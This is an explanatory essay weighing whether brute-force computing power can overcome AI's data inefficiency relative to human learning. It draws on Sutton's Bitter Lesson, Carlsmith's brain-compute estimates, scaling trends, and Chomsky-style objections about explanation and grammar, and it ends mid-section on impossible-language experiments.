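# Can Brute-Force Computing Power Overtake the Efficiency of Human Thinking?

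## What the question compares: computing power, data and learning efficiency

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems today learn from enormous amounts of data, such as text, images or practice attempts, adjusting themselves until they perform well. People learn from far less data and use far less energy. But computing power has grown quickly for decades, and researchers and philosophers disagree about whether that growth can make the human advantage irrelevant.

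One side holds that enough computing power can make up for a machine's inefficiency. On this view, a machine that needs a thousand times as much data or electricity as a person may still outperform that person if it has a million or a billion times as much computing power.

The other side holds that the human mind works on a different principle. People can learn from little data because they look for explanations of why something happens, which also let them work out what would happen if things were different. On this view, a machine that fits patterns to data cannot do this, and more computing power would only let it fit more patterns.

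"Power" and "efficiency" each cover several quantities, and these do not always move together.

### How a model learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and training sets them. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the actual next token. The loss is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.1 when *p* is 90% and about 4.6 when *p* is 1%. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to more text.

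Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. It is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. People often confuse the two, but FLOP is an amount, like litres, and FLOP/s is a rate, like litres per minute.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, gives the figures needed to estimate a model's training compute. The model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 1.55×10¹³, or about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Developers usually add a further stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

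### Data, compute and energy

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner driver who passes the test after twenty lessons is more data-efficient than one who needs sixty. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. But the program became stronger than any human player, so this is not a comparison at equal skill. The learning gap is the factor by which AI systems need more data than people to reach a comparable skill. For language, it is many thousands.

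Compute efficiency is how little calculation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. A shopper buying forty tins at the same price can add the price forty times or multiply once. AI developers work hard to find similar shortcuts, and a larger training run does not make up for neglecting them. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than had been used for any earlier model, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that rival laboratories had made.

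Energy efficiency is how little energy a system needs for a job, as when an LED lamp gives the same light as an old filament bulb on a fraction of the electricity. Here the machines do better than their reputation. Computing for AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, but according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview by a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. A 1,000-watt oven gets through 10,000 joules in that time. A human brain, at about 20 watts, takes a little over eight minutes to use as much. If a question would occupy a person for half an hour, the chatbot may well answer it on less energy than the person's brain would spend, although the same chatbot needed vastly more text to learn how. (This leaves out the energy of training, which the developer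 spreads over all the queries, and long tasks cost far more than a single query.)

So a system can use less energy than another but need far more data. It can also need less data but more computation. For example, a student who reads one textbook ten times needs less material than a student who reads five textbooks once, but spends twice as many hours reading.

### Brute-force search and brute-force learning

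Brute force means getting a result through a lot of search or training with a general method, rather than through knowledge or insight that someone built in. Extra computing power helps search and training in different ways.

Brute-force search happens when the system acts. A chess program that examines millions of positions before each move is searching, and so is a thief who tries all thousand settings of a three-digit padlock and has to start over at the next one. Brute-force learning happens beforehand, on a very large amount of data, and stores what was learned in parameters that every later use can draw on. Training can take far more computation than a single use. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

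Many systems use computing power for both training and search. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained on games, but the system still searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. Language models now also search when they work through long chains of reasoning or try many candidate solutions in parallel.

The objection that machines need too much data applies much more to learning than to search. A faster machine can search through more options in the same time, but to learn more, it normally needs more data as well as more speed.

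### The brain in numbers

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over thirty years, it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an American household uses in one year. The brain has around 86 billion neurons and, by common estimates, 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Researchers extrapolate these synapse counts from small samples of tissue, and some estimates are higher.

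People often compare synapses loosely to parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, has about one parameter for every 36 to 54 synapses. We can conclude little from this ratio because a parameter is a single fixed number once training ends, whereas a synapse keeps changing over several timescales, and neurons also signal by routes that bypass synapses.

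How much calculation would do the brain's work is harder to say. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and considered four ways of estimating it:

- The mechanistic method asks how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. In its simplest form this is a multiplication. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on about one signal a second, and each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations to model, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
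- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up from there to the whole.
- The limit method starts from energy. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so 20 watts can pay for at most about 7×10²¹ erasures a second.
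- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around inside the brain. Carlsmith treats it only briefly.

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method and finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough given the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. They do not measure what the brain itself does, and more efficient software might need less. They also assume that the computer has enough memory and fast enough internal connections, which are often the tighter constraint in practice. The biology is also very uncertain. Neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like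 the worm across a wide range of situations. He also warns that his choice of experts may have biased the estimates downward.

### The machines of 2026 beside the brain

The largest AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its peak rate at 2.2×10²¹ operations a second, its power at 946 megawatts and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. About 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chips of 2023 and 2024, would match that rate. A site at New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic has slightly more power, about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Four in five of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

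How Colossus 2 compares with a brain depends almost entirely on which of Carlsmith's figures one picks.

| FLOP/s that would match a brain | Brains' worth of calculation in Colossus 2 | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 220 million | Colossus 2 ahead by about 5 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.2 million | Brain ahead by about 20 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 22,000 | Brain ahead by about 2,000 times |
| 10²¹ | 2 | Brain ahead by about 20 million times |

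The comparison is crude because the machine's figure counts operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, and because a data centre rarely reaches its peak speed or gives all its chips to one job. Still, the common claim that the brain is enormously more energy-efficient than a computer is less certain than it sounds. The brain does use far less energy in total. Colossus 2 at full power uses as much in twenty seconds as a brain uses in thirty years.

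Training compute is measured as a total, so comparing it with the brain's rate of computation requires choosing a period of time. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the total would be 10²⁶. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The biggest runs of 2026 were probably larger, but developers seldom publish the numbers. When they publish too little, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

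Unless matching a brain takes well more computation than the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the largest machines already have more raw computing power than a brain, and the largest training runs have used more computation than a brain performs in thirty years. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain why people can still do things that machines cannot.

### Doublings and years

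What "a million times more powerful" means depends on the starting point. Colossus 2 already has a million times the computing power of one brain, using Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Computing power would have to double twenty times to reach a million times that of today's machines (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and thirty times to reach a billion.

How long computing power takes to double depends on what one counts. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time stayed at nine months, a millionfold increase would take 15 years and a billionfold increase between 22 and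 23.

That figure covers everything the industry sells in a quarter, not the power of one machine, and much of its growth comes from buyers spending more. Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If total capacity grows 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar only 1.5 times, spending must be rising by roughly two thirds a year. After fifteen years at that rate, spending would be more than two thousand times its starting level. This calculation doesn't show whether money, electricity and physics would allow that.

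Individual chips have improved more slowly than total computing power. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 from 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, which is fewer than eight doublings in about nine years. Single sites have grown faster because their owners keep adding chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster still, at about five times a year since 2020.

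| What grows | Time to double | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in a leading training run | 5 months | 9 years | 13 years |
| Capacity of the largest single site | 7 months | 12 years | 17 to 18 years |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 15 years | 22 to 23 years |
| Performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 34 years | 51 years |

The bottom row is for a buyer whose budget never grows. All four rows extend the recent pace and leave out improvements in software.

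Computing power has grown by factors this large before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute behind the most notable AI models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010, mainly because developers built larger machines. At that rate, compute grows more than a billionfold in fifteen years.

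## The case that enough computing power makes inefficiency unimportant

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument for relying on this growth. Sutton, a computer scientist, helped found reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn from trial and reward. He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

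### Sutton's argument

A researcher who wants a better speech recogniser this year is limited to roughly today's computers. The obvious approach is to build in what people know about speech, which Sutton says always helps in the short run. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it is available soon after a typical research project ends. Two kinds of method, search and learning, can use the extra computation, while built-in knowledge helps about as much on a faster machine as it did before. Sutton thinks this knowledge often becomes a hindrance, because it complicates programs and takes up time that researchers could have spent on methods that scale. The knowledge-based program's performance levels off, and a program that relies on search and learning overtakes it.

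He gives the example of a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants using statistical models that did much more calculation.

Performance per dollar has lately doubled about every 1.7 years. If expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general one with ten times the compute, a buyer on a fixed budget would make up the difference in under six years. A thousandfold advantage would last about 17 years. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year would close the tenfold gap in 17 months and the thousandfold gap in a little over four years. These rough estimates assume that the advantage equals a fixed multiple of compute, which is not always true.

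Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover them for itself. He does not claim that any method will work if the computer is big enough, and his argument leaves open whether today's learning methods are the right ones.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, while IBM estimated that a player of Kasparov's skill examines about three. In three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions and Kasparov, by that estimate, about 540.

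Computers needed an enormous speed advantage over Kasparov before they could beat him. In the 1980s ChipTest, the student project that led to Deep Blue, examined 50,000 positions a second, some 17,000 times Kasparov's rate, but could not come close to beating a world champion. The 1996 version of Deep Blue examined about 100 million a second, or 33 million times his rate, and still lost the first match 4–2.

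Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on abstraction and analogy, has pointed out that good human players need little search because they grasp what kind of position they face and plan from there. The better a player is at abstraction, the less search the player needs. This is a fair objection to treating Deep Blue as a model of thought. But if abstraction reduces the need for search, then enough search can replace abstraction, provided that the possibilities do not multiply faster than the machine can follow them. Chess met that condition. Go offers many more moves at each turn, and programs succeeded at it some twenty years later, only after they had learned from self-play to judge which positions were good.

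Deep Blue also relied on more than brute force. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, if the pawn blocking a rook's path had a chance to capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would get for a clear path. Its designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Between the two matches, IBM doubled the machine's speed, but it also brought in grandmasters and gave the team a way to adjust the evaluation between games. So we can't tell from the result how much of the improvement came from speed.

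Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that a program with no built-in chess knowledge would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Two decades later, AlphaZero, a program of this kind, surpassed the programs that relied on such knowledge. Sutton was right about the long-term trend, but built-in knowledge was valuable for those twenty years.

### How more text changed the ranking of algorithms

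Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker and had to decide whether to look for a better algorithm or for more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they compared the two options on words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task suits an experiment because any well-edited text supplies the right answers without anyone labeling examples by hand. The program hides the word and chooses between the candidates.

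Researchers at the time usually trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, trained several learning programs on larger and larger portions of them, and tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging the results over ten sets of confusable words. The simplest program only counted which candidate had appeared next to the same neighbouring words, while the others used a wider range of clues.

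*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a second paper by Banko and Brill, reports that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best program trained on one million. Twenty times as much text therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The ranking also changed as the amount of text grew, with the crude program falling from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion.

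The experiment undermines the habit of judging methods on small amounts of data, because the best method at one scale can be the worst at another. It hardly counts against sophisticated methods, since the program that fell behind was the simplest of them.

The improvement took a thousand times as much text. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 98.8%, which cut the errors to about a third, and accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which cut them by a little less than half. Banko and Brill then examined the errors one program still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the word that would have indicated the right choice had not appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the clues the program used could not settle the question, however much text it had. A later paper, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable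 estimates*, found that for some words even a billion words did not give a stable estimate of how common the word is.

Banko and Brill also tried replacing correct answers with labels generated by computer. They trained ten classifiers on a million words, used them to label new text, and retrained them on the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" reached 97.2% with 100 million words of this machine-labelled text, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million, slightly below where it had started.

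### Convolution and the vision transformer

When Sutton wrote his essay, image recognition still depended on convolutional networks, which have one important piece of structure built in. They slide the same small filters over the whole picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a cat's ear looks the same anywhere in it. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has much less structure built in. The vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and has to learn from examples how the patches relate.

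Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared transformers with convolutional networks in 2020. After training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but they were ahead after training on about 300 million photographs. When both were trained on parts of the larger collection, the convolutional networks were clearly better with 9 million images and worse with 90 million, so their built-in structure stopped helping somewhere between those sizes.

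However, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that convolutional networks matched vision transformers when both had similar computing budgets and a very large set of images. In this case, scale removed the advantage of built-in structure without making it a handicap. Sutton makes the stronger claim that such structure eventually holds back progress.

### Where built-in knowledge keeps its value

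Some knowledge has lasted much better. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that certain particle physics problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the physical laws. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This boundary seems sensible, because a symmetry of nature holds exactly and leaves a larger machine nothing to correct, while a rule of thumb about rooks is only roughly right and will eventually hold back a program that can learn something better.

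Nielsen also objects that Sutton picked his examples from problems that had resisted explicit rules. In other areas of computing, such as factoring large numbers, he argues that better algorithms from human understanding had contributed far more to progress than faster chips. He adds that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which is little help to someone choosing a method now. He treats the bitter lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind and expects that combining knowledge and computation will often work better than either alone.

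### The scaling hypothesis

A year after Sutton wrote about methods in general, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder claim about neural networks, prompted by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3's design was already old, but it had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to do so.

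In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the idea. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, compute is essential but people still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

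Branwen argues that a program that only predicts text will learn something deeper than patterns because memorising becomes the harder option. For example, there are a million sums of two numbers below a thousand, so a table of answers needs a million entries, while the method of adding digits and carrying takes up very little space. A small model that sees a few hundred sums can memorise the answers, but a model that sees sums of every length, scattered through a large part of the internet, predicts better if it finds the method.

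Branwen follows this process through the stages of training, measuring loss in bits per character. One bit is the loss from guessing a fair coin toss.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
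| 1 to 2 | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

Branwen expects to find reasoning in the last stretch of training. Mistakes such as having ice cream melt in a freezer, or forgetting that a character has died, seldom affect how well a model predicts the next letter. Even choosing "he" or "she" at random adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss. A small drop in loss late in training can therefore reflect a large gain in ability. This also helps explain why these models need so much text, since almost everything else reduces the loss more and the model learns it first.

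Branwen himself had doubts about the argument for years. It reminded him of mathematical procedures that solve every problem in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. He thought prediction might require more text than exists, or that the models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 convinced him otherwise, but he admitted that nobody could say which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

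Branwen's record since then is mixed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he expected that the largest vision models would no longer be fooled by images subtly altered to trick them. In a note added in 2025, he called this unproven. He also hoped that a network even simpler than the transformer might replace it, but he later wrote that such networks remained distinctly inferior. The general trend he bet on continued, but some design choices still mattered.

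### Hinton's suggestion that machines learn better

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has questioned whether the brain has a better learning method than these networks, a point that defenders of brute force usually concede. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. In an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised, Hinton said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has 500 billion to one trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it may therefore have a much better learning algorithm than the brain.

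This comparison measures knowledge per connection, not knowledge per example. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 100,000 of them for every second of a thirty-year life, while Kimi K2 trained on about fifteen tokens for every parameter, so the brain has far more connections relative to its experience. Backpropagation could be better than the brain's method at storing a lot of knowledge in a small network but worse at learning from a single afternoon.

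A few months later, Hinton discussed learning from few examples on a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), an MIT research centre that studies brains and machines. He said people had been comparing a blank network with an MIT undergraduate, who has a rich prior, meaning everything the student already assumes before seeing the new task. If the network is instead a large language model with a prior of its own, he said, the difference in efficiency is much smaller. He added that digital intelligence may be the better form, one that could not have evolved because it needs too much energy. He had believed for fifty years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but said he no longer really did.

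### Whose knowledge is in the data?

The prior that Hinton describes comes from text that people wrote. Anna Rogers, who studies language models at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks this undermines the usual reading of Sutton. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, from a hard one, that scale is all you need. She doubts that language models support even the soft reading. Their developers stopped writing grammar rules by hand, but the models now depend on more human knowledge than ever through their training data.

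In the longer version of her argument on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, Rogers explains why the comparison with games fails. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs and select which situations to practise, and every result is sure to be correct. But people have to write texts, the quality of a text depends on why they wrote it, and developers must take what exists. She thinks artificial text can teach a model the form of a good summary but cannot supply new facts about the world.

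Sutton has partly agreed. In a September 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, Sutton called it an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also include a great deal of human knowledge. He wondered whether systems that learn from their own experience would replace language models. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made a similar point on the CBMM panel when he compared the internet's role in AI to that of coal and oil in the Industrial Revolution, as a store of fuel that already existed.

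Rogers's objection is a good one against the claim that computation alone produced the results, but it is weaker against the claim that computation can make inefficiency unimportant. A machine that needs a million times as much text as a child can still learn the language if enough text exists, and so far it has. The objection does suggest that the likely limit is data. Where human records are sparse, more chips will not make up for the missing data unless the machine can produce reliable experience of its own.

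### Paying for training once

There is also an economic argument that works even if today's machines learn very badly, as Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks they do. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, asks the reader to imagine someone who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, because the training would take most of a lifetime and the graduate could then work on only one project at a time. An AI company can train a model on the same code in a data centre and then use it in billions of sessions.

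A training method that costs a thousand times as much adds no more to the cost of each use if the result is used a thousand times as often. Hypothetically, if training a model costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, training adds 10 cents to each session. If a person's education costs $200,000 and the person works for 10,000 days, education adds $20 to each day. The model cost 5,000 times as much to train, but even if it needs a hundred sessions to do a day's work, training adds only $10 to that work, half the figure for the person. These figures exclude salaries and the electricity for each session.

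The calculation depends on many people wanting the same thing. Patel notes that the common tasks of accountants, analysts and programmers meet this condition, and he takes the AI companies' revenue as evidence of how valuable such tasks are. But a procedure that only one firm follows may come up fifty times a year, so the cost is spread over very few uses. Patel also doubts that the waste ends with the first round of training, though Hinton's remark about priors might suggest it does. AI developers still hire at least hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. For jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, he thinks training in advance may not be enough. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

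Unreliable answers add a cost that training budgets leave out. An article on the economics website Econlib appraises Sutton's essay and describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale improves average quality but leaves the errors uneven. The things a system knows are like lamp posts at irregular distances along a road. More posts make the average dark stretch shorter, but a person who stops at a random point is more likely to be in a long dark stretch than a short one, because the long ones take up more of the road. Users therefore run into more errors than the average suggests. A firm that cannot tell in advance where the errors are has to pay someone to check the work every time it uses the model, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

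## The case that human thinking works on a different principle

Noam Chomsky, whose theories have shaped linguistics since the 1950s, takes the efficiency of human thinking as evidence that people do something the machines do not do at all. Supporters of brute force see it as a head start that a machine with enough computing power can overcome. *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), contrasts programs like ChatGPT, which search huge amounts of text for patterns, with the human mind, which works with small amounts of information and seeks "not to infer brute correlations among data points but to create explanations".

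### The apple, the child and the impossible language

The essay uses a falling apple to distinguish description, prediction and explanation. "The apple falls" describes what happened, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts what will happen. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity, so it covers cases that nobody has observed. The essay argues that machine learning is limited to description and prediction.

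The second argument is about how children learn grammar. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the sentence's structure, not on word order. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that children get this right although they hear few sentences that would teach them the difference. They conclude that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of limits on the kinds of language a person can learn.

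The third argument proposes a test for those limits. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that no human language has rules that depend on counting words, such as placing "not" after the fourth word of every sentence. A learner with the right inborn limits should find such an impossible language very hard to learn, but according to Chomsky and colleagues, language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They compare this to being able to learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round.

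### Related arguments from Deutsch, Lake, Pearl, and Felin and Holweg

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations, then look for faults in them, partly by experiment. Data help them choose between guesses but never supply the guesses. Deutsch's example is the calendar. For decades, every year he had lived through began with "19", so simple extrapolation would have predicted that the next one would too. He was not surprised when 2000 arrived, because he knew how calendars work. He also knew that the next year to begin with "19" was 17,000 years away, an interval nobody has ever experienced.

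In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three other cognitive scientists tried to list what people bring to learning. Infants already expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, and they treat other people as agents with goals. Older learners build causal models, combine familiar parts into new wholes, and use what they learned in one task to learn the next. The paper compares people with a DeepMind program on the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. The program trained on about 924 hours of play, and the people had about two. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or finishing just ahead of a friend, but the program would have needed retraining. Lake and his colleagues offered their list as advice for building better machines, not as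 proof that machines must fail.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. He explains it in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie.

| Rung | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What goes together? | Do patients who take the drug recover more often? |
| Doing | What happens if someone intervenes? | Would more patients recover if everyone took it? |
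| Imagining | What would have happened otherwise? | Would this patient have recovered without it? |

Answers on a lower rung do not generally settle questions on a higher one. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients take a drug and 40 of them recover, while only 20 of the other 50 do. The drug may work, or it may be useless and the patients who chose to take it may have been only mildly ill. If everyone took it, 80 would recover in the first case and 60 in the second. A million more records of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, but choosing who takes the drug by lottery would.

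Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, two management scholars, apply a similar idea to invention in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that people can hold a belief that goes against the available data and use that belief to decide which new data to look for. In the late nineteenth century, much of the evidence seemed to count against powered flight. The geologist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs much more than 50 pounds. The Wright brothers still believed that flight was possible. They divided it into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and tested their ideas on gliders and in a wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg think that a program trained on the writings of the time would have repeated the prevailing doubts.

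The flight example is slightly oversimplified. Otto Lilienthal had already made some 2,000 glides and engines were getting lighter, so the evidence was less one-sided than LeConte's argument about birds suggests. Many other inventors had theories of flight that failed. The Wrights' advantage was that they tested theirs well, and a machine may also be able to do this.

### The shared argument in five steps

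These writers disagree about much, but one argument combines what they have in common:

1. People arrive at knowledge, such as the grammar of their language, that their data alone do not determine.
2. They must therefore contribute something themselves, either inborn limits on what they consider or explanations that they invent and criticise.
3. Machine-learning systems contribute nothing comparable and will fit any pattern in the data.
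4. Patterns in data do not tell a learner why something happens or what would happen if someone changed it.
5. More data and computing power will therefore not enable these systems to do what people do.

Chomsky's essay supports all five steps. Lake and his colleagues argue mainly for the first two, and Pearl for the fourth. Deutsch would disagree that inborn limits are the main point, since he thinks people can come to understand anything that can be understood.

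### Do children learn from too little data?

Any finite set of sentences fits more than one grammar, so the first step is true of every learner in a weak sense. The argument for universal grammar depends on the stronger claim that a learner without inborn grammatical knowledge would choose the wrong grammar.

The question rule above has been a standard test of this claim. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which neural networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025, other researchers used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. A learner needs some preference to choose between the rules, but in this case a general preference was enough, without built-in grammar.

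Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, draws a much stronger conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024). He argues that the models have acquired most of English grammar without any of the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. He concedes that they trained on at least a few thousand times as many words as a child hears. But he cites research in which models picked up most features of grammar from 10 to 100 million words, and suggests that the rest of their training went mainly into other things, such as knowledge of the world. If so, comparing a child's total input with a chatbot's greatly overstates the gap for grammar.

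Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the ability to become fluent after so little exposure is what a theory of language has to explain. A model that needs several orders of magnitude more data does not explain it. They also doubt that a learner open to a very wide range of languages can succeed with a realistic amount of data and time.

Piantadosi answers that a wide range of possibilities need not require so much data, because a single piece of evidence can rule out half of them. Twenty perfect yes-or-no clues can pick out one grammar from about a million, and forty can pick out one from about a trillion, so a learner with a million times as many possibilities needs only twice as many clues. Ordinary sentences are rarely such good clues, and a learner also has to find the candidates worth testing. Still, the arithmetic shows that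 having few inborn limits does not by itself explain why language models need thousands of times more text than children.

No one has shown that adding the missing limits would solve the problem, either. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) believe that children have inborn knowledge of language that the models lack. Yet their paper, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reports that a recent attempt to give a neural network something like a universal grammar did not make it much more data-efficient. People clearly contribute something to their learning, but it is still unclear whether that is grammar, general knowledge of objects and people, or a better way of learning.

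### Experiments on impossible languages

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones, and their essay linked to one experiment for this claim. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published that experiment in 2020. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on altered English, for example with part of each sentence reversed. The networks still learned to match singular verbs with singular subjects.

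Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a larger test. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on about a dozen altered versions of it, repeating each training run five times. The altered languages fell into three groups:

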